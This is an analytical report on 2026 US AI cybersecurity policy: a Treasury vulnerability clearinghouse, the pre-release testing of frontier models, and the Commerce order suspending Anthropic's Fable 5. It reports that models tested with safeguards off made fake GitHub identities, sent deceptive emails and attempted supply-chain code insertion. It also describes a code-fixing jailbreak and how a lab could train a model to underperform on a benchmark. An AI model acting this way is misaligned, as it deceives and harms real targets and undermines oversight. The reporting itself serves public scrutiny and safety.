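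Banks have a particular reason for caution because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is part of the Treasury. A bank that reports a serious flaw is therefore telling the department that houses its supervisor. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reported a lawyer's warning that sharing flaws through Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that unclear protections could make companies hesitate, especially when no fix exists yet.

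A collection of unpatched flaws would also be a very attractive target. Moussouris asked why attackers would break into more than a thousand software projects if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The danger depends on how long the reported flaws stay unpatched and how much detail the database holds, neither of which is public.

The Treasury's own security record may make companies hesitate to send their secrets to a Treasury programme. In November 2026 its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, took systems offline after an intruder got into some of them, according to *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026). Investigators had found no evidence that its main databases were breached. The attack is only indirect evidence about Gold Eagle's security, since VINCE runs at Carnegie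 Mellon.

### What the clearinghouse has done

At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had begun taking in and prioritising flaws from several industries. This statement from the administration that created Gold Eagle is the main public evidence of its work. The government has published no figures for the clearinghouse's members, its staff, or the flaws it has received, confirmed or helped to patch. Officials did not name the open-source groups and infrastructure companies taking part, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*.

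In a fact sheet of 14 August, CISA described Gold Eagle more narrowly than the launch announcement had, as software for collecting, confirming and deduplicating reports of flaws found by AI. It also told people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE. The software would be useful, but it covers only part of what the order asked for.

CERT/CC may be too small for even this narrower job. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the centre could not afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Software can sort reports, but a person still has to contact a maintainer who doesn't answer email or settle an argument over whether a flaw is serious.

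Little is public about the Treasury's work with the largest banks. On 3 June, Bessent told the Senate Finance Committee that he had brought the banks' leaders together with the heads of the AI labs. He said the banks had the strongest cybersecurity departments and that "the rest of industry can learn from them", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). There are no public figures for how many flaws the banks found or fixed, or for what they passed on to smaller firms.

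Small banks need the help more, since few of them can pay specialists to check a model's findings. In section 2(c) of the White House order, Trump told CISA, rather than the Treasury, to make it easier for community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities to get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The government has not published how many small banks have received access. The clearinghouse could still help a bank without its own model by telling it which update to install first.

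Moussouris wants the government to record a baseline now, so that people can later judge whether the clearinghouse helped. The time between a confirmed report and an installed patch would be a more informative measure than the number of reports received, because many trivial reports would make the clearinghouse look successful. Separate figures for large and small organisations would make the measure even more informative.

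### The British exercises

The UK government has published more about a smaller project. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly in-person sessions where staff used frontier models to scan public source code from nine departments. They recorded 407 findings, some of them serious, including ways to bypass a login or run commands on a server remotely.

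The organisers gave each team access to models and let it design its own method. One team wrote five sets of reusable instructions for Anthropic's Claude. Another ran ordinary scanning programs first, then used models to check the results and work out how an attacker might combine several weaknesses. A third built a six-stage process, using each stage to challenge the findings of the one before.

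The centre concluded that models worked best on narrow tasks inside a structured process, and that many models scanned code about equally well when the process was good. This fits Epoch AI's view that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but not clearly better at finding them. The centre's conclusion also suggests that a clearinghouse could do much of its scanning without the most restricted models.

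The exercises cost £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 for each of the 407 findings. That excludes staff time, and departments already knew about and had guarded against some of the flaws. The teams also found that agents flagged possible flaws faster than people could check them. Moussouris fears the same bottleneck at CERT/CC.

British departments fixed all the critical and high-risk weaknesses they judged exploitable. Gold Eagle cannot yet show a result as good, but the British task was easier because the source code was already public and the departments that owned it could order their staff to repair it. Gold Eagle has to persuade private companies to report flaws and unpaid volunteers to fix them.

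### Arguments over the Treasury's lead

The practical case for the Treasury rests mostly on Bessent, who has access to the president. In Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, an unnamed source says companies and infrastructure operators trust him as "a sober actor". The Treasury also has ties to the large banks, some of which were early users of Mythos. These connections could help bring companies into a voluntary scheme. The Treasury's power to impose sanctions is less relevant, because sanctions can punish a foreign hacker but can't fix flaws in software such as a payment library.

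Several security experts think CISA should lead the clearinghouse. Moussouris argued that researchers and software makers had trusted CERT/CC for decades and had working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury had neither those relationships nor the mission. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software security company Corridor, pointed out that Congress had already assigned CISA to warn people about flaws. CISA also had experience with the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool. After attackers exploited it, CISA and private companies spent months tracking down affected systems.

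Stamos goes further and sees no need for a government clearinghouse, because the private sector is already doing the work. IBM and Red Hat have started a coordination project called Lightwell, the Linux Foundation has Akrites, and Chainguard has Athena. Some of these companies sell security products, so they have an interest in the government staying out. But their projects make it harder to justify a new federal body that only collects reports. The government's case is stronger when it can contribute secret intelligence or reach organizations, such as water companies, that don't know about these projects.

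CISA's weakness complicates the argument for giving it the lead. Besides losing many of its staff, the agency has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office, and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million, according to the Brennan Center. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) cites an industry source who said the staff cuts had left companies unsure whom to share information with. Choosing a department that could act immediately made some sense in June. But the administration caused much of CISA's weakness, and the clearinghouse still depends on the agency's staff and systems.

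The NSA has plenty of technical expertise but would be an awkward public leader for the clearinghouse. It spies on foreign computer systems, which sometimes means exploiting flaws that nobody has patched. A company that reports a flaw might fear that the agency would rather exploit it than help fix it. The NSA can advise the clearinghouse without running it.

The day after Trump signed the order, Representative Michael McCaul asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin why CISA would not lead. Mullin answered that the biggest threats from AI involved financial gain, and that the Treasury and CISA could combine their separate powers, FedScoop reported. The first reason is weak, because criminals also attack hospitals for money, and that does not make hospital software a matter for the Treasury. The second is better, but it would apply equally well if CISA led and the Treasury helped.

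In the Senate, Mark Warner told Bessent that a purely voluntary scheme would put the banking system at risk and called the order a "watered-down" version of an earlier draft. Bessent replied that the only change had been to cut the deadline for the clearinghouse from 90 days to 30.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, sent Bessent a letter with broader criticism the same day. In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, she argued that the administration was weakening bank supervision just as AI made attacks easier. She objected in particular to a proposed rule that would narrow what counts as an "unsafe or unsound" banking practice. Under the rule, examiners could act on a security weakness only if material harm to the bank's finances was likely, not just possible or plausible.

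Suppose the clearinghouse told a bank about the flaw in the payment library and the bank did nothing. Under the proposed rule, an examiner would have to show that an attack was likely, which is hard to do before anyone has exploited the flaw. Examiners would keep some power because, under the proposal, cybersecurity deficiencies can still be unsafe practices. But Bessent's April warning mattered to the bank chiefs because examiners could follow it up, and the rule would reduce examiners' power to do so.

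Warren asked eight questions and requested answers by 16 June. She asked, among other things, whether the Treasury had assessed the effect of CISA's staff cuts and how it was reducing banks' shared dependence on a few outside suppliers. Nearly all the major banks use some of the same cloud and security companies, so a flaw at one supplier could affect many banks at once.

### Bessent and Cairncross

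The administration was also divided over who should lead. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had run the first response to Mythos, but four officials and five industry representatives told Politico they feared he lacked the urgency and technical knowledge for the job. Politico's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had told Bessent he was worried about the speed of the government's response.

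Axios reported that Cairncross and Bessent were at odds by June. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. A White House spokesperson said they were "working closely together". Both accounts could be true, since officials can work together on a project while competing to control it. Both men publicly supported Gold Eagle in July. The reports of a clash rely on anonymous sources who may have taken sides, but both outlets reported the complaint about urgency.

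The dispute matters beyond the two men because the National Cyber Director's job is to coordinate the agencies. Lawfare called the episode a test of the idea that someone in the White House should coordinate them. The order added to the problem by putting the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse and requiring it only to consult the director.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In September, Trump said he would appoint an AI adviser, or "czar", and create an AI force. Some people expected him to choose Bessent, who had just led talks with China in which the US proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other about AI safety. Trump ruled him out on 25 September, saying Bessent did not want the job and was doing too well at the Treasury to move, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026).

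On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred name for AI. He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Bessent and Vice President JD Vance are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said the group would consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

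Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out that CISA had no visible place in the new group. Clayton has access to the intelligence agencies' knowledge of foreign hackers, but he does not run the system that helps American software makers fix their products. If the Force sets priorities for that work without CISA, the Treasury may be the only member directly responsible for the clearinghouse.

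The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. This started a 120-day period that runs to about mid-February 2027. At its first official meeting, the Force commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models and accountability for them.

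The first of these subjects overlaps with the clearinghouse, but the charter does not change the executive order that gave the clearinghouse to the Treasury. Bessent therefore continues to run it, while Clayton leads the wider policy discussion. The National Cyber Director's position is less settled. In late November the White House was reorganising how it handles cyber policy and operations after a leadership shake-up, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

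## How the government tests a model before release

In a briefing, officials have to rely on the lab's description of its model. To check that description, they need early access, meaning they can use and test the model before it goes to outside partners or the public. How much they can learn depends on what the lab lets them do with the model.

### Four degrees of access

Testers learn the least when they have only a customer's access to the model. They send requests through the company's service and see how the finished product behaves, including how often it refuses dangerous requests and whether known jailbreaks still work. They don't learn what the model could do for someone with a jailbreak the testers hadn't thought of. This access carries little risk for the company, which can watch the account and close it. However, the company could also read the testers' questions and train its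 next model on them.

Labs often remove a model's safeguards for CAISI, so the model tries to write an exploit when asked instead of refusing. The lab can switch off its classifiers for a single account, but it may need a separate version of the model to remove refusals trained into the weights. Anyone who stole the testers' login could use the model without these safeguards to attack computers.

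A model without safeguards can also cause harm on its own. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested models with internet access and the filters against cyber misuse turned off. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute found 19 actions outside the limits of the test in 122 runs of seven models. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, but its researchers do not fully understand why the models acted against real targets.

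A secured environment reduces this danger. Testers work on closely guarded government computers, which they can cut off from the internet. They can also use material that they could never send to a private company, such as a flaw known only to an intelligence agency or a copy of a military network. CEPA, a think tank, considers such information one of the main reasons to have government testers. CAISI's agreements with the labs allow for classified testing, and staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to NIST. However, the lab may not see the tests, so if officials tell it that the model did something alarming, its engineers may be unable to reproduce the result or fix the cause.

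Officials can test a model most thoroughly when they have its weights. They can run as many tests as their hardware allows, retrain the model to see how easily its refusals can be removed, and study its internal calculations. But the lab risks losing its most valuable asset, because it cannot recall the weights once someone copies them. Testing in a secured environment can carry the same risk, since a model running on an isolated computer needs its weights there too. The lab could reduce this risk if its own staff installed the model and kept control of the machine.

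### What the June order provides

In section 3 of Executive Order 14409, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a testing procedure. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, among others. The text published by the White House does not mention CAISI by name.

The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring them. The British institute's version, which is partly public, has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. They cover subjects such as cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average pass rates on the expert tasks:

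| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

The next step was to choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Trump gave this decision to the director of the NSA, after consultation with other officials. On the British tasks, for example, a threshold of 60% would cover GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. A threshold of 50% would also cover GPT-5.4 but not Opus 4.7, which scored less than four points lower. The American threshold is not public. It is also based only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was weak at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

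A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days. The order requires "appropriate" protection for the lab's confidential information and intellectual property, along with cybersecurity, nondisclosure rules, limits on use and precautions against insider threats. For example, officials might have to keep a lab's methods from its competitors and record which employees access the model.

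The order leaves the details of these protections to the agencies, and under section 5 it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If an official leaked a lab's secrets, the lab would have to rely on a contract or some other law, so a careful lab would want a signed agreement before handing over anything valuable.

Finally, the lab and the government can together choose trusted partners, the organisations that get a covered model early so that they can secure important systems. There is a good case for this, because the lab knows what its model can do and the government may know which power company or bank most needs early access. But early access is also a commercial advantage, so officials who help choose the partners are helping some companies against their competitors.

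The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence.

### When the 30 days begin

The 30-day period comes before a lab releases a model to "other trusted partners", not before the public release. News reports often miss this, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to security defenders on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. Under the order's wording, officials could have had the model from 31 August, 30 days before the defenders. If the period were instead counted back from the public release, it would have started on 13 September, and officials would have had the model only 17 days before the defenders.

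The order's wording makes more sense for restricted models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to dozens of organisations but did not plan a general release, so a review tied to public release might never have started.

The length of the review was also in dispute. On 19 May, the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on a draft order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). The draft reportedly set the period at 90 days, while companies wanted 14. Argon's review would have had to start on 2 July under the 90-day period, or on 16 September under the 14-day one.

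A 90-day review is long for this industry. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 only 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, so a review of the older model could have continued after it was no longer the company's best. In 14 days, officials could run an existing benchmark, but they probably couldn't warn the owners of vulnerable systems and help them install patches. Thirty days is a reasonable compromise if the agencies are ready when the model arrives. They weren't in April, when CISA waited about two months for access to Mythos Preview.

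If the reports about the draft are right, Bessent gave the Senate an incomplete answer in June when he said that only the clearinghouse's deadline had changed.

### What is known of the August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nearly everything known about its contents comes from unnamed people whom officials or companies briefed on the meetings.

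These people told Axios that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the lab doesn't release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source said the definition amounted to telling labs "you know what I mean". The classified threshold may make the definition more precise, and a lab can ask whether its model qualifies, but a lab that doesn't know roughly what the framework covers may not realize it should ask.

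The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and explicitly avoids restricting them after release. This is an odd gap. Testing before release matters most for these models, because the developer cannot take back the weights once people have downloaded them.

The practical argument for the gap is that it spares American companies trying to catch up, and that the Chinese developers who worry Washington most would probably not volunteer anyway. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about this. But the gap may not help American open-weight developers much. Nolan reported that some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

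Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release, since testing only an early version can lead officials to underestimate a model. For example, the British institute first tested a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, and the final version was a substantial step up, according to thezvi's blog post *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. However, waiting until a model is nearly finished leaves the lab less time to correct a serious problem without delaying the launch.

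During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. The government may therefore get the weights, but the published accounts do not make this clear. Officials from several agencies, rather than a single office, would review the models, so CAISI's share of the work is unclear.

Axios' sources also said that "employees would be limited from accessing models", without saying whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the lab's own staff. That would be a significant restriction, because labs often use new models internally for months, and an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the breach of Hugging Face. It might also keep the lab's engineers from working on their own model for a month. But the phrase appeared next to the rules on storage and logs, so it may only limit how many government employees can use the model. Either way, a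 review just before launch would come too late to prevent many internal accidents. Nolan reported that OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face breach back to tests in early May.

Companies may disagree about the terms even among themselves. They had seen a draft and sent back changes, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text at the August meeting, so they were "essentially relying on memory", Axios reported on 9 September. Axios also reported that the framework had no process for telling the public about incidents caused by unreleased models. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

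The White House has apparently not published the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that it was unpublished on 10 September, and no release has been reported since. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the text from four agencies on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued when they did not produce it. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the group also asks who takes part and what legal authority the government is using.

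### Which models officials have tested

The government has reviewed several major models in 2026, but it has publicized the tests much more than the results. NIST announced more than 40 completed evaluations without naming the models or giving scores. CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos Preview in April, but the best public results for that model come from the British institute.

Anthropic's next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had been on sale for three days when the Commerce Department issued its order in June. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned to the market, according to Forlini. Reviewing the models after release had two drawbacks that early access is meant to avoid. Customers lost a product they had begun to use, and anyone who wanted to misuse the models had already had three days to try.

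The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came closer to the procedure in the order, although the framework did not exist yet. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic withdrew its models. In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Hadas Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, for CNN, cites a source who said both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. That comparison is the closest thing to a public result from the American review. OpenAI accepted the limit, but Altman told employees it was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after news of the request.

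The joint choice of partners seems to have continued after that release. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, two people told CNBC in July that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the organisations in their restricted programmes. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and told Quartz (2026) that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

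Google said on 21 July that it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and it later took part in the process with Argon. No findings from the American reviews of either model are public. Meta was slower to join. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House was still urging Meta to submit models for a review that OpenAI and Google had already joined.

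Britain's AI Security Institute has been more open, even when the results embarrassed a lab or the institute itself. In July it published an incident report on the 19 actions, and on 1 October it described new security measures for its tests. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out more unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. Such a result gives customers a reason to limit what the model can do without supervision. If American testers found the same thing before the release, they did not tell the public.

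### Should the tests be secret?

The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A realistic hacking test might use a flaw that nobody has patched or show which foreign networks an intelligence agency has studied, and publishing it would help attackers.

Secrecy also makes the scores more meaningful, because a lab that knew the tasks could train its model to get a misleading score. The lab might prefer a low score, since a model below the threshold avoids the review. It could train the model to fail the published tasks while leaving most of its hacking ability intact. Secrecy also depends on the degree of access officials have, because the lab may be able to read any questions they run through its ordinary service.

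A Semafor columnist made a broader case for secrecy, arguing that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities for attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also thought the public was not missing much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. His description of the science is fair, but it is also an argument against secrecy. If the tests are still crude, outside researchers could help improve them, and customers should know that a tested model is not necessarily safe.

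Outsiders currently have no way to judge the tests. If officials announced that a model had scored below the threshold, a bank deciding whether to prepare for new attacks would want to know how long the testers let the model work, what tools they gave it, and whether they tested the final version. A weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless, and if the test is secret, its flaws may go uncorrected for a long time.

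The secrecy also puts small labs at a disadvantage. A start-up that has not seen the framework cannot plan for a month of review or estimate what a high-security environment will cost. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they know too little about the process. The largest labs had read a draft and asked for changes. Knowing the rules gives them an advantage even if the changes they asked for were fair.

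In September, 28 organisations from the left and right, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that officials might have to withhold some parts for national security, but argues that the public should know the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

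The coalition has the better argument. The order classifies the benchmark but does not require officials to keep the procedure around it secret. They could publish the definition of a covered model, the timetable, the list of reviewing agencies and the protections for companies without revealing any test questions. The White House may have a better reason for keeping the framework private than any its defenders have offered, but it did not respond when Semafor asked why.

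Whether to publish the exact threshold is a harder question. Publishing it would help small labs prepare, but it would also give every lab a number to stay under. Officials could instead name the released models that would have met the threshold. A lab whose new model was about as capable as one of those would then know to contact them.

### American testers first, British testers second

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the leading American labs have voluntarily let it test models before release. The institute therefore depends on the labs' goodwill and, as later became clear, on the US government's.

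On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

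Anthropic seems to have complied. It had not given the institute Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". It said it was working with the US government to include more American and international partners as quickly as possible. OpenAI declined to comment.

A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. One was that US systems should be secure before the labs shared the models with partners. The other was that "they're American companies" and the government had followed this policy with every new frontier model.

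The request fits section 3 of the order if the British institute counts as a trusted partner, because the government's 30 days come before release to other partners. But it was unclear in August whether foreign governments could be partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether the request applied an agreed rule or added a new one.

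The security reason makes sense for partners who will use a model widely, since each new user is another chance for someone to steal or misuse it, but it is weaker for a small team of government testers. The British institute also helps secure American systems, because Americans use the same models and can read its findings. The official could have cited the institute's July tests, in which models targeted real people and organisations, but did not.

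Testing in sequence also takes longer. If American officials used their full 30 days and the British then needed two weeks, a lab would have to wait about six weeks before releasing the model to partners or go ahead without the British results. Both teams could test at the same time if the lab gave them separate access through its own service. But the two governments might then ask for different tests and fixes, which CEPA warns could leave companies with inconsistent and overlapping rules.

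The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the labs could again give Britain early access without upsetting the White House. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release and that Britain had worked closely with the US to preserve this. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, according to Stan (2026) in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

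It is unclear whether American testers still go first. Labs might now give both governments a model on the same day, or let the British start once the Americans have finished, as long as both finish before release. Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but he also told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

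## Whether the cooperation is voluntary

No law requires labs to take part in briefings, early access or the Treasury's clearinghouse, but it is harder to tell whether a lab could decline without suffering for it.

Cooperation is voluntary when a lab can decline without officials treating it worse afterwards. It is pressured when the lab has no legal duty to cooperate but has good reason to think officials will treat it worse if it refuses. It is compelled when a law or an official order requires it, with penalties for disobedience.

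Compulsion is fairly easy to prove, because a document usually cites the legal power being used. The best evidence of a free choice would be a lab that refused to cooperate and then released its model without trouble. A lab's consent is weaker evidence, since a lab may also consent out of fear. Signs of pressure include an official's threat, a penalty for another lab that refused something similar, and a lab's decision to drop a plan it openly preferred.

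In June 2025, Anthropic told a House committee that it tested models with NIST but kept "full autonomy over when and whether to release AI systems" (Clark, 2025). A year later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to its newest models.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners.

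Anthropic let government officials test the model before the launch. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The American testers' conclusions are not public, so they may have had doubts that Anthropic did not mention.

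On Thursday 11 June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent received a warning in a phone call with Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud. The call set off the events that led to the order, Fortune (2026) reported. In about 24 hours of talks that followed, senior officials tried to get Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, a summary of Politico's reporting.

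David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). An official also told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get a pause. Sacks has often clashed with Anthropic, but the company did not deny in either of its two public statements that officials asked. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Both accounts could be true, since officials could have asked for a withdrawal over the phone without sending the evidence.

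On Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. "Foreign national" covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

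Although the order did not bar Americans from using the models, Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An ordinary account does not show whether a user in Chicago is a citizen or a visitor from France. Many people also reached the model through their employers' software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the restriction could extend to internal tools and automated agents that send requests to the model. In those cases, Anthropic might see only a company's account and not the person behind the request.

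Reddie suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But Anthropic could hardly have built a system for checking passports that evening. The company says the order took effect immediately. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer against the government, says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

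This was compulsion, though if Sacks's account is right, it began as a request, and Anthropic learned the consequences of refusing only after it had refused.

### What Amazon's researchers found

The reported jailbreak was quite simple. Anthropic described it as asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of source code and fix any flaws. The model found several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

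Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block any request that did not look clearly safe, including many that were probably harmless. It argued that Amazon's researchers had only got some of these probably harmless requests through, and had not reached the dangerous abilities that the classifiers were meant to block. To test this, it gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

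Anthropic was testing a claim about its own product, but others broadly agreed with it. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The officials still had some reason to worry. If other models can find the same flaws, Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but the same trick might have worked on harder targets where only Fable 5 could succeed. Anthropic's first statement also left out the exploit code and mentioned only minor, already known vulnerabilities. An official who had heard about the exploit from Amazon might have thought Anthropic was understating the problem.

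The administration gave other reasons too. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks. That reason would apply to any model this capable, even one that nobody had jailbroken. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments were CAISI's job. If CAISI did assess the risks before the order, its findings are not public.

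### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the legal site Just Security. It had never before used one to restrict access to an AI model.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the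 models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and Lutnick's order also covered Canadians and Britons.

A larger difficulty, set out in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is whether using a model counts as an export at all. US rules treat a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. But Fable 5 users never see the model's weights or source code, and the Commerce Department itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export.

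Commerce's best reply would be that a foreign lab with enough access to Fable 5 might copy much of what makes it valuable through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has often warned about this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software, which comes as object code, the form a computer runs. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude object code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

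The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who work directly with the weights, because anyone who has the weights has the technology itself. It probably went beyond what the law allows when applied to ordinary customers. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items. Some lawmakers may therefore think Commerce lacks this power now, although Congress sometimes passes laws only to settle a doubt.

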